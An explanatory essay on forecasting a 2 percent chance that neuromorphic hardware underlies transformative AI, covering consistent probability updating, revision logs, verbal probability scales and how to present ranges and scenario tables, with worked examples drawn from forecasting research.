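Forecasters should give at most a 1/*x* chance that their probability will ever rise *x*-fold, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). A sound estimate of 2 percent therefore has at most a one-in-two chance of ever reaching 4 percent, and at most a one-in-25 chance of reaching 50 percent. To see why, suppose the forecaster stops revising the 2 percent estimate if it ever reaches 20 percent. Averaged over all futures, the final estimates must still come to 2 percent. If more than one future in ten reached 20 percent, those futures alone would push the average above 2 percent.

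Forecasters can use this limit to test small estimates before any outcomes are known. Suppose a forecaster gives 2 percent to each of forty unrelated scenarios. On average, no more than four should ever reach 20 percent. If ten do so within three years, either the original estimates were too low or the forecaster is overreacting to news. The test is much weaker for forty scenarios about AI, because one surprise could change all the estimates.

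Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a limit on the total amount of movement. They square each change in the estimate and add the squares. If the question eventually gets a definite answer, the expected total is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. The reason is that successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so the expected sum of their squares equals the expected square of the whole change from start to finish. The estimate ends at 1 with probability *p* and at 0 otherwise, which gives

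> *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

For an estimate that starts at 2 percent, the expected sum of squared changes is 0.0196. A jump from 2 to 12 percent adds 0.01 and a fall back to 2 adds another 0.01, so one round trip slightly exceeds the expected total. That doesn't prove a mistake, because a few futures contain far more movement than the average. An observer could reject a single estimate at the usual 5 percent level only if its total reached 0.39, or about twenty round trips. An estimate that hardly moves isn't suspicious either, since a scenario can fade from 2 percent to zero in tiny steps.

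The test works better on many questions together, but Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main version only for data with a total movement of at least 3. Estimates that start at 2 percent would need about 150 resolved questions to reach that total. In a geopolitical tournament with nearly 300 questions and over 3,000 forecasters, they found that estimates moved 20 percent too much on average. Their measure detects beliefs that tend to drift back toward 50 percent, which for a forecaster at 2 percent would mean an estimate that keeps gradually rising.

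### Changes that a forecaster can see coming

The average change should be zero, but its direction can still be predictable. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They should be 99 percent confident that it will make them more certain. But they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance, because there is also a 1 percent chance that it will drop to zero.

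The neuromorphic estimate is lopsided in the same way. In the race, most of the probability came from futures in which the incumbent stalls. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a stall, and the estimate would be 8.8 percent with one and 0.3 percent without. There is then an 80 percent chance that the forecaster will lower the estimate once it becomes clear whether the incumbent has stalled. Lowering it now would ignore the 20 percent chance that it will rise instead.

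An unlikely event can also become predictably more likely for a while. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat has an 80 percent chance of approaching a waterfall, and any waterfall has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill the passengers. The chance of death is therefore 8 percent. It has an 80 percent chance of soon rising to 10 percent, when no sign appears saying the river is safe, even though the passengers will probably survive.

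Carlsmith is more worried about people who see exactly what they predicted and are alarmed anyway. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance that a future AI model will be "scary smart". If they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent after seeing such a model, and at 10 percent otherwise, their estimate today should be 42 percent. But before the model exists, they may imagine that seeing it would raise their estimate to only 20 percent, which makes today's estimate 18 percent. Carlsmith came to think one of his own estimates was too low for this reason. He had given a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then, which implied only about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if they did.

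Someone forecasting neuromorphic AI can make the same mistake with a product launch. If they see a one-in-three chance that a leading AI company will announce a spiking model within five years, and know the announcement would move their estimate to 10 percent, today's estimate should be at least 3.3 percent. Otherwise, they should decide now that the announcement wouldn't justify such a strong reaction. Carlsmith usually trusts the later judgment because it rests on more information, but makes an exception for known biases. For example, a person with a fear of flying shouldn't raise today's estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know they will feel frightened on the plane.

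### When nothing happens

A quiet period is evidence too, and its effect depends on the question. Suppose neuromorphic hardware has a 2 percent chance of producing transformative AI within 15 years, with the same hazard rate throughout. The hazard rate is then about 0.13 percent. After five years without success, ten years remain, and the chance is

> 1 − 0.98^(10/15) = 1.3%.

After ten quiet years, the estimate is 0.7 percent. Augenblick and Rabin use a similar model for a politician who will win unless a gaffe occurs before election day. Each day without a gaffe raises the politician's chances a little.

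The running scenario, however, is a race whose only deadline is 2100. If both sides had known, constant rates and no deadline, a year without a winner would not change the challenger's chance of winning, which would equal its share of the combined rate. But the incumbent's rate is uncertain, and a long wait suggests that it is low. The next table uses the same inputs as the starting estimate. Factories for neuromorphic hardware take ten years to build, and the hardware then has a 0.2 percent chance a year of reaching transformative AI. The incumbent has a 20 percent chance a year, or 1 percent if it has stalled.

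| | Now | After five years without transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the incumbent has stalled | 20% | 39% |
| Estimate if the factories are on schedule | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Estimate if the factories are still ten years away | 1.9% | 3.7% |

Five quiet years would more than double the estimate if the factories stay on schedule, and nearly double it even if neuromorphic hardware made no progress. This is a larger version of the waterfall. With these inputs, there is a 56 percent chance that the incumbent wins within the five years and the estimate drops to zero. In the other 44 percent of cases, the estimate averages 4.3 percent, so the overall average is 1.9 percent.

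The trigger has its own deadline. If it is equally likely to occur in each of the four years from 2027 to 2030, the probability that it occurs by the end of 2028 is 30 percent if the scenario is coming and 3 percent if it isn't. If it hasn't occurred by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.97, or 0.72, which lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.5 percent. If it still hasn't occurred by the end of 2030, the estimate falls to 0.86 percent. These figures assume we learn only that the trigger hasn't occurred. Learning that transformative AI hasn't arrived either would push the estimate back up.

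### How good forecasters revise

The best evidence on how people revise forecasts in practice comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 of its forecasters on 481 geopolitical questions in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020). The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed theirs by 11 points.

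Forecasters who made small, frequent changes had an average Brier score of 0.29 on questions not used to classify them, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, rare ones. (The study used a version of the score that runs from 0 (best) to 2.) Frequent updaters improved more as a question went on, while those who took small steps were mostly better from the start and so didn't need large corrections.

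Shrinking every revision to imitate forecasters who update in small steps would be a mistake. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with smaller steps, the scores became up to 4 percent worse, while enlarging the steps by 20 to 30 percent made the scores 0.3 percent better. About an hour of training, which included base rates and combining sources, led people to take smaller steps and improved their accuracy, though they were not told to make smaller revisions.

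The larger steps seem to conflict with Augenblick and Rabin's finding that beliefs move too much. A possible explanation is that people overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster with this habit could swing back and forth too much and still end up too far from the truth.

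The results apply only partly to the neuromorphic question. Half of the tournament's questions were open for 81 days or less, and most of the news about them was subtle. A rise of 11 points from 2 percent also takes a likelihood ratio of more than 7, much higher than the same rise from 40 percent requires. The size of a revision to a small probability is therefore better judged by the change in the odds.

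### Finding triggers worth watching

An informative trigger has a reasonable chance of occurring and would change the estimate a lot if it did. According to Morris, many short-term questions in the 2022 extinction tournament failed as early warnings because experts and superforecasters, who disagreed strongly about the long-term risks, often expected the same short-term results. If two people both give an event a 7 percent chance, its outcome can't show which of them is right about the long-term risks.

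The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more systematic method. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Each person gave a probability, named events that would change it a lot, and estimated what the probability would be after each one. The interviewers usually asked for events at three successive dates, so that the answers formed a path of increasingly strong warnings. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own probability of extinction.

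To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues measured how much uncertainty an answer would remove on average. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

> *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The value of a question is the average percentage by which its answer would reduce current uncertainty. Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 scored nine times as high, on average, as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths that people fail to respond to effectively, would reduce uncertainty by 6.3 percent, compared with 0.28 percent for the best platform question.

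The factor of nine is rough because it comes from eight people's quick judgments about tiny probabilities. The scores also measure how much people *expect* to learn, and until the questions resolve, nobody will know whether people revise their estimates as they said they would.

For the neuromorphic scenario, the same calculation gives an uncertainty of 0.141 bits at a probability of 2 percent. Learning whether the spiking-model trigger occurs would reduce this by 20 percent on average, to 0.113 bits. That reduction is three times the best score in the study, so the assumed likelihoods of 60 and 6 percent may be too favorable, though it could also mean that the scenario does depend on one step. Learning whether an electricity shortage occurs removes only about 1 percent of the uncertainty, using the earlier illustration in which the scenario has a 3 percent chance with a shortage and 1.6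 percent without. Someone with a few hours a month for this question would do better to spend them on training results than on electricity prices.

The study set a minimum probability of 10 percent for events, sometimes assuming that an earlier event on the path had already happened. That keeps people from naming spectacular events that will almost certainly never happen, but it is restrictive for small estimates. By the consistency test, an event with a 10 percent chance can't raise a 2 percent estimate above 20 percent. The spiking-model trigger, at 7.1 percent, would narrowly miss the cutoff. A forecaster could add an easier version of the trigger, such as matching a transformer at three times the cost, and give it a smaller effect on the estimate.

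The full method takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews or help from language models. Publishing the result takes less effort. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists the extinction question with four of the indicators and asks for forecasts of extinction with and without each one, so readers can see in advance how forecasters expect to revise their estimates.

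### Repeated news and weak news

Suppose a laboratory trains a good spiking model, and the forecaster gives the result a likelihood ratio of 2. The laboratory's paper, a press release and five news articles all describe it. Counting the result once raises the estimate from 2 to 3.9 percent, whereas counting all seven reports as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 2⁷, or 128, and raises the estimate to 72 percent.

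The correct likelihood ratio for each new item takes the earlier items as known. Once the paper is out, an article that only repeats it is equally likely whether or not the scenario is coming, so its ratio is 1. A replication by another laboratory has a ratio above 1, but usually below that of the original result, because a sound result was likely to replicate anyway. The same applies to a funding round that follows the paper.

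*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests an automatic version of these updates, in which a language model estimates the likelihood ratios. To reduce double counting, it uses a "tempering" factor that weakens each update. With a factor of one-half, each ratio of 2 would count as 1.4, and the seven items would still raise the estimate to 19 percent. Tempering helps when evidence partly overlaps, but it can't replace checking whether all seven items repeat one result. The researchers also chose the factor on the same sample they used to test it, so it may work less well elsewhere. Their system also hides the current probability from the model while the model judges new evidence, which is easy to copy and keeps the old number from influencing the ratio.

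Press releases are weak evidence even when nobody repeats them. Neuromorphic companies need investors and customers, so they will announce breakthroughs in almost any future. If the chance of at least one impressive announcement in a year is 95 percent when the scenario is coming and 90 percent when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.06 and the estimate rises to 2.1 percent. A forecaster who instead raises the odds by a tenth for each of twelve monthly announcements will reach 6 percent by the end of the year. The pattern found by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler suggests that the same person may react too little when a real trigger occurs. Writing down the ratio beforehand helps with both errors.

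Language models can read far more news than a person, but they shouldn't do the final arithmetic themselves. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt. With suitable tools, however, current models could already make complex updates. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and more capable models were more consistent, although it covered only models that had not been further trained as assistants. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats the martingale property as a test of a model's beliefs and cites earlier experiments in which modern models failed it. It is sensible to have the model estimate the probability of the evidence with and without the scenario, and to have a short program multiply the prior odds by the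 ratio of those two probabilities.

### Keeping a revision log

A log lets readers see later why the number changed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers keep revising their risk models as they get results from evaluations, incidents and deliberate attempts to break their systems, and that the models account for dependencies between events. A log entry should therefore note whether its evidence overlaps with anything already counted. Here is an illustrative entry for the neuromorphic estimate.

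| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | December 31, 2028 (scheduled check) |
| Estimate before | 2.0% |
| News about training | No spiking model has met the trigger in two of its four years |
| Likelihood ratio | 70% / 97% = 0.72 |
| News about the race | No transformative AI has arrived by any route since 2026 |
| Likelihood ratio | 100% / 70% = 1.43 |
| Overlap | A company announced a small spiking model in June; it didn't meet the trigger and gets no separate update |
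| Estimate after | 2.1% |
| Next check | December 31, 2030, or when the trigger occurs |

The 100 percent follows from assuming that the factories take ten years. If neuromorphic hardware will be first, nothing else can have arrived by 2028. The 70 percent comes from the race's inputs for the incumbent. Multiplying the two ratios treats the observations as independent, which is only roughly true, because an early win for the incumbent would also leave less time for the trigger to occur.

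The estimate barely changes, but the entry is still useful because it records two effects that happened to cancel. Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate. Doing the calculation each time makes it harder to confirm an old estimate out of habit.

The log should separate revisions based on evidence from revisions made for other reasons. If the forecaster starts counting hybrid systems, the estimate may rise from 2 to 10 percent because the question has changed. If someone finds an arithmetic error, the entry should record the error and give no likelihood ratio. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" when a number was simply wrong, since consistency with an old mistake has no value.

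After several years, the forecaster can look for a pattern in the entries based on evidence. If similar announcements have raised the estimate eight times and their absence has never lowered it, the forecaster can predict another increase. The forecaster should then either raise the estimate now or give the next announcement a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

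## Choosing a point, a range or no number

The revision log gives the neuromorphic scenario a single figure. The Longterm Wiki gives a range of 1–3 percent, and many scenario planners would give no probability. A range is the easiest of these to misread because it can mean several things.

### What "1–3 percent" can mean

The precaution from the earlier example costs 15 units and would prevent 1,000 units of harm, so it is worth buying if the scenario's probability is above 1.5 percent. A planner who reads "1–3 percent" can't tell whether to buy it, and the best next step depends on where the range came from.

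| Origin of the range | What the planner should do |
|---|---|
| Some forecasters say 1 percent and others say 3 | Find out why they disagree, then combine their answers |
| Further work could move the estimate to 1 or 3 percent | Compare the value of that work with its cost |
| The forecaster refuses to be more exact | Look for actions that make sense at both ends |
| The forecaster rounded | Ask for the original figure |

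When a range shows disagreement, its width is a poor measure of how much anyone knows, since five panelists who all say 2 percent may all be guessing.

If the range reflects what further research might show, the planner can calculate what that research is worth. Suppose a month of research would move the estimate to 1 or 3 percent with equal probability. Without the research, the planner uses the average of 2 percent and buys the precaution, for an expected gain of 20 − 15 = 5 units. With the research, the planner buys only if the estimate rises to 3 percent. That gives an even chance of gaining 15 units or nothing, an average of 7.5 units. The research is therefore worth up to 2.5 units, provided it finishes before the planner has to decide.

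Suppose a forecaster would buy a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens for $1 and sell it for $3, but won't name a price in between. This gives the planner nothing to research, but a range of 1 to 3 percent is still enough for many decisions. The planner can buy a precaution that costs 5 units, which is worth it even at 1 percent, and reject one that costs 40, which is too expensive even at 3 percent. A precaution that costs 15 is worth buying at 3 percent but not at 1, so the planner has to decide on other grounds, such as whether it has further benefits or can wait.

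Rounding is the simplest case. Someone who calculated 2.2 percent may write "1–3 percent" only to avoid looking too exact.

People also use ranges to show how solid their evidence is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate the probability that a judgment is true from the confidence analysts have in that judgment. Most people would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads with high confidence, while a 50 percent estimate for an unfamiliar election might be little more than a guess. US intelligence agencies blurred this distinction in their 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The assessment gave no probability, so readers couldn't tell whether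 the National Security Agency thought the claim less likely or only had weaker evidence.

### When the planner needs one figure

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, point out that if a probability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, the range has the same expected value as its midpoint. For example, a probability equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3 percent can be treated as 2 percent. They add that using the midpoint instead of the range is valid for probabilities but not for uncertain quantities, such as the cost of a factory.

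One could also argue that small probabilities belong on a logarithmic scale, where 1 to 2 percent is as large a step as 2 to 4. If the probability is spread evenly over that scale, its average is

> (3 − 1) / ln(3/1) = 1.8 percent.

The planner's expected harm is 20 units using the midpoint and 18 using the logarithmic average, so the precaution is worth buying either way. The choice of method matters much more for a wide range. For a range of 0.1 to 10 percent, the midpoint is about 5 percent and the logarithmic average is 2.1 percent. Someone who publishes a range that wide should say which single figure they would use.

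### The case for giving no probability

The Centre for Future Generations gave no likelihoods for its AI scenarios, so that policymakers would take each one seriously, but it did include many numbers within them. For example, it assumed that the computing used in the largest training run would at first grow 2.5-fold a year in its slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in its fastest. It considers the comparison between scenarios more useful than any single data point. This is a reasonable way to show what each future would be like, but a government deciding how many power plants to approve needs to know which growth rate to plan for, and will have to estimate the likelihoods itself.

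Climate scientists have disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions and gave none of them a probability. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a danger is, and would make their own guesses if experts gave no estimates. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the scenarios' main authors, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which researchers can't measure repeatedly as they can a natural process. They feared that expert guesses would hide the uncertainty behind numbers that looked scientific.

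Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that a forecast of emissions is awkward when its readers can change the outcome. The neuromorphic scenario has a milder form of this problem, because a government that reads a low estimate may decide not to fund the chips. A forecaster can handle this by giving one probability if the government funds the chips and another if it doesn't.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster could get such a probability from past cases, a theory or personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no suitable past cases and no theory that would yield a number, which leaves only judgment, and that nobody can measure how good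 people's judgment is on such questions.

Their point about measurement also applies to the neuromorphic estimate. Their point about past cases is weaker here, because the forecaster can at least count earlier changes of dominant hardware.

John Maynard Keynes made a similar objection in 1937, when he wrote that some matters offer no scientific basis for calculating a probability. One of his examples was how soon a new invention would become obsolete. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) go further in *Dark Speculation*, arguing that people can't list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list of outcomes is incomplete. This objection is strong against a table that claims to cover every possible disaster, but weaker against a single yes-or-no question, because "the first transformative AI system depends on neuromorphic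 hardware" and its opposite together cover every case.

### Why leaving the number out doesn't remove it

A planner who declines the 15-unit precaution is acting as if the probability were below 1.5 percent, even if nobody has written that number down. Leaving it unstated prevents others from challenging it.

If a report describes a probability only in words, readers may also infer a very different number from the one the writer had in mind. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30 percent chance of success. Their written report to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote it thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favorable and approved the invasion, which failed.

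Neither argument shows that the numbers are any good. To test that, Friedman and Baker's team used forecasts from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, in which 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider category, as if the forecaster had chosen a word instead of a number, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. If the exact numbers were arbitrary, the rounding should not have made the scores worse.

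| Forecasts rounded to | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven terms on the current US intelligence scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal steps | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three levels, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two levels, likely or unlikely | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages look large partly because their original errors were so small. Their median losses were much lower, from 1.7 percent on the current US scale to 142 percent on a two-level scale. The 1.9 percent loss for all forecasters is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although their median loss of 1.2 percent can be distinguished from zero.

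Rounding the smallest probabilities had mixed results. With seven equal steps, every forecast from 0 to 14 percent becomes 7 percent. This made the superforecasters' scores in that range 86 percent worse on average. For all forecasters together, scores worsened by 3.4 percent on average but improved by 0.5 percent at the median. Under the logarithmic rule, rounding improved all forecasters' scores by 1.1 percent on average and 7.5 percent at the median. Nearly certain forecasts that turn out wrong score very badly under that rule, and 19 percent of all the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 percent. So for many ordinary forecasters, moving an extreme number toward the middle corrected some of their overconfidence.

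Even the superforecasters' results don't show that anyone can tell 1 percent from 3. Friedman and colleagues also calculated the smallest number of equal steps to which each person's forecasts could be rounded without detectably reducing their accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was about 11, which makes each step roughly nine percentage points wide and puts 1 and 3 percent in the same step. The method was deliberately cautious and may have missed finer skill at the bottom of the scale.

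The Brier score also understates how much rounding can distort a planner's estimates. Suppose an event would cause 1,000 units of harm and its true probability is 2 percent. Reporting 7 percent makes the expected score only 13 percent worse, but it raises the planner's estimate of expected harm from 20 units to 70.

The study's questions also limit what it shows. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and every question eventually had a clear answer. Nassim Taleb has criticized Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, for relying on yes-or-no questions, because they leave out how large the harm would be. The study refutes the general claim that precise personal judgments about complicated events are arbitrary, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is about events that have never happened and may be decades away.

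People who worked in teams, had an hour of training or answered more questions could support finer distinctions between probabilities, which is encouraging for anyone setting up a panel. Education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting accuracy.

### What numbers do to the people who use them

Officials often avoid probabilities because they fear that an exact number will make a guess look scientific and encourage people to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 people in two advanced military education programs, mostly American officers. Participants read invented situations, such as a plan to rescue hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the suspected building, and others that the chance was 65 percent. They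 then rated their support for the raid, and their support for waiting for more information, from 1 to 7.

Reading numbers made people more cautious. In the second program, average support for the raid was 5.3 among those who read words and 4.5 among those who read numbers, while support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. In the first program, the overall drop in support was only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. About 1,500 members of the public were also less willing to act when they read numbers. There was no sign that reading numbers made people reckless, but more caution isn't always better, since a rescue can come too late.

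The experiment used few small probabilities. Most of the probabilities in the hostage story were between 35 and 80 percent. Nobody knows whether "2 percent" makes a reader more careful than "very unlikely", or makes them stop reading.

Participants were less accurate with numbers than with words when they had to make the estimates themselves. On 35 questions about world affairs, officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who chose from seven terms. The gap arose because the percentage answers were further from 50 percent. Terms such as "remote" have no exact meaning, so Friedman and colleagues scored them in several ways, and the gap ranged from 6 to 14 percent. Among the better half of the forecasters, the gap was too small to detect.

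A larger study suggests that using words instead of numbers doesn't prevent overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzes more than 60,000 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty countries. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance of being true were true 32 percent of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time. That 12 percent is more than twice the upper limit on the current US scale, where "remote" means 1 to 5 percent, but it falls within the range on an older scale with seven equal steps, where "remote" went up to 14 percent. A vague word can thus make a forecaster look well calibrated simply because it covers a wider range of probabilities.

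These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, and officials would take more care over a real decision. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence also improved the average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274. Such reading would be easy to add before a panel gives its first estimates, but it wouldn't tell panelists whether to raise or lower an estimate of 2 percent. The study's correction moves every estimate toward 50 percent, which would be absurd for one unlikely route among many.

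Friedman also found that asking about one possibility at a time can inflate estimates. Some officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 percent. An organizer who wants a number for neuromorphic hardware should therefore ask about its competitors in the same question.

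### The same probability on official scales

A common compromise is to use words with official definitions. Three such scales would classify the ends and middle of the published range as follows.

| Scale | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | "Exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) | "Extremely unlikely" (0–5%) | "Extremely unlikely" (0–5%) |
| US intelligence | "Remote" (1–5%) | "Remote" (1–5%) | "Remote" (1–5%) |
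| UK National Risk Register 2025 | On the border of levels 2 and 3 | Level 3 of 5 (1–5%) | Level 3 of 5 (1–5%) |

The same 2 percent is near the bottom of the first two scales and in the middle of the British one, which has levels for much rarer events. Readers could get opposite impressions of how seriously to take the scenario, depending on which scale they see.

On the US scale, the estimate could triple from 1 to 3 percent without changing its label. The IPCC's categories overlap, so a 2 percent event is both "very unlikely" (0–10 percent) and "unlikely" (0–33 percent). Readers may take those words to mean a probability much higher than 2 percent. A review by Mosteller and Youtz, which Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser used to check their scoring, put the usual meaning of "unlikely" at 16 percent and "very unlikely" at 8 percent.

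A label also needs a time period. The UK register rates accidents and natural hazards over five years, while the neuromorphic estimate extends to 2100. A 2 percent chance spread evenly over 74 years is about 0.14 percent in any five-year period. That is below the register's 0.2 percent upper limit for level 1, so the scenario drops from the middle of the scale to the bottom.

Better words would help somewhat. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from evidence about what people think probability terms mean. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. But a set of seven terms is too coarse to distinguish 1 percent from 3 percent. A summary can include a label with the number, as in "remote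 (about 2 percent)", but the label shouldn't replace the number.

### Planning without a probability

Some planning questions don't need a probability and can be answered with a storyline, which is a consistent account of how an unlikely but harmful event could unfold and what would follow. The IPCC used storylines for some outcomes in its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change. In one, sea level could rise by nearly two meters by 2100 if emissions were very high and poorly understood processes made the ice sheets collapse quickly. The IPCC gave this no exact probability, but engineers can still check whether a flood barrier would hold against that rise.

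A neuromorphic storyline might describe a laboratory that trains a powerful system on chips that regulators don't track, because the rules were written for GPUs. Officials could use the storyline to find gaps in the rules, but not to decide how much to spend on closing them.

A planner can also look for decisions that turn out reasonably well across many possible futures. Suppose the planner has three options. Doing nothing costs nothing now, yearly monitoring costs 1 unit and prevents 40 percent of the harm, and the full precaution costs 15 units and prevents all of it. The table shows each option's expected total cost, including any remaining harm.

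| Probability of the scenario | Do nothing | Monitor | Full precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 2.2 | 15 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 15 |
| 2% | 20 | 13 | 15 |
| 3% | 30 | 19 | 15 |
| 5% | 50 | 31 | 15 |

If the planner believes only that the probability is between 0.2 and 3 percent, monitoring is the safest choice. Its loss is never more than 4 units above that of the best option, whereas the loss can be 15 units above it for doing nothing and about 13 for the full precaution. The planner can therefore choose monitoring without settling whether the estimate should be 1 or 2 percent.

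But the planner must decide which probabilities to include. If the range extends to 5 percent, monitoring can cost 16 units more than the best option, and the full precaution becomes the safer choice. Leaving out probabilities altogether makes the choice more sensitive to what is included. The planner would then compare only "it happens" with "it doesn't", and would buy the full precaution because 15 units is so much less than 1,000. The same reasoning would justify buying a 15-unit precaution against every catastrophe anyone could describe, which would cost 600 units for forty catastrophes.

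### Letting different people write the story and set the number

Carpenter and Ezell's team would use both stories and probabilities, with different people producing each. The idea comes from US terrorism insurance, where the government gives insurers a detailed fictional attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks them to estimate their losses. For AI, one group would write a story about a catastrophe, and a separate group with insurance experience would estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The first group would then publish the story with the estimates, and the process would repeat with a new story.

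Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year and would do 1,000 units of damage. Its expected loss is 1 unit a year. If analysts who study only past events have a 30 percent chance of thinking of it, their estimate will on average be 0.7 units a year too low. The method adds such events to the calculation one at a time.

Having one group write a scenario and another estimate its probability should reduce the tendency for people to become convinced by a scenario they explain. The writers can make the story as vivid as they like without defending a number, and the estimators can decide that the event is almost impossible. However, the estimators still read the story, so vivid details can still influence them.

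Adding up the estimates can also give the wrong total. A bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in the city. If the estimators judge only the exact story, the total leaves out thousands of similar attacks. If they judge the whole class of attacks, two stories about the same class count it twice. The organizer needs to define each event separately from its story and make sure that no events overlap.

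The case for the method is so far mathematical, and it measures other analysts' errors against the method's own estimates. It therefore assumes that those estimates are sound on average, but they can't be checked against outcomes because the disasters are imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and show that overanxious estimators could make the result worse. They also warn that malicious people, or AI systems with harmful goals, might learn from published stories, and suggest keeping some of them private.

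### Which form to use

The choice depends mainly on what the reader has to do with the estimate.

| Form | When it fits |
|---|---|
| One figure | Someone has to compare costs, rank scenarios or revise the estimate later |
| A figure with a range | The decision would change within the range, and the publisher can say what the range means |
| A range alone | The forecaster really has no preferred figure, and the decision is the same at both ends |
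| A verbal label | Only beside a number, for readers who need a quick impression |
| A story without a number | The purpose is to find weaknesses or prepare a response |
| No probability, with the reason stated | Nobody has defined the event well enough to say later whether it happened |

The last row omits a weak basis for the number because the publisher can report that weakness beside the figure. For the neuromorphic scenario, the entry could read: "2 percent, assuming transformative AI arrives before 2100. Slightly different but reasonable assumptions give 1 to 4 percent. The evidence is weak, and we don't expect it to improve much before 2030."

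## Laying out a scenario table that does not hide the tail

The 2 percent estimate will usually be one row in a table of scenarios. The other rows affect how people read it and can also change the number a forecaster writes down. The Longterm Wiki's tables contain several common mistakes.

### Auditing the wiki's two tables

The breakthrough row's 3 percent is already at the top of the wiki's 1–3 percent headline range. The headline can therefore be right only if, in every other row, neuromorphic hardware has no chance of being dominant when transformative AI arrives.

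The row for an energy crisis that forces a paradigm shift gets 10 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the headline. If half of those futures end with neuromorphic hardware dominant when transformative AI arrives, the table's total for that outcome is 8 percent, and if all of them do, it is 13 percent. Either the headline is too low or the row also covers other futures, perhaps shifts to optical chips or shifts that come after GPUs have already produced transformative AI. The wiki could fix this by splitting the row into futures that count toward the headline and futures that don't.

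The rows also describe different kinds of things. An energy crisis is a cause, "remains niche" describes a market, and transformative AI is a consequence. None of the rows has a deadline, so neuromorphic hardware could remain niche until 2045 and then have its breakthrough, which would fit two rows.

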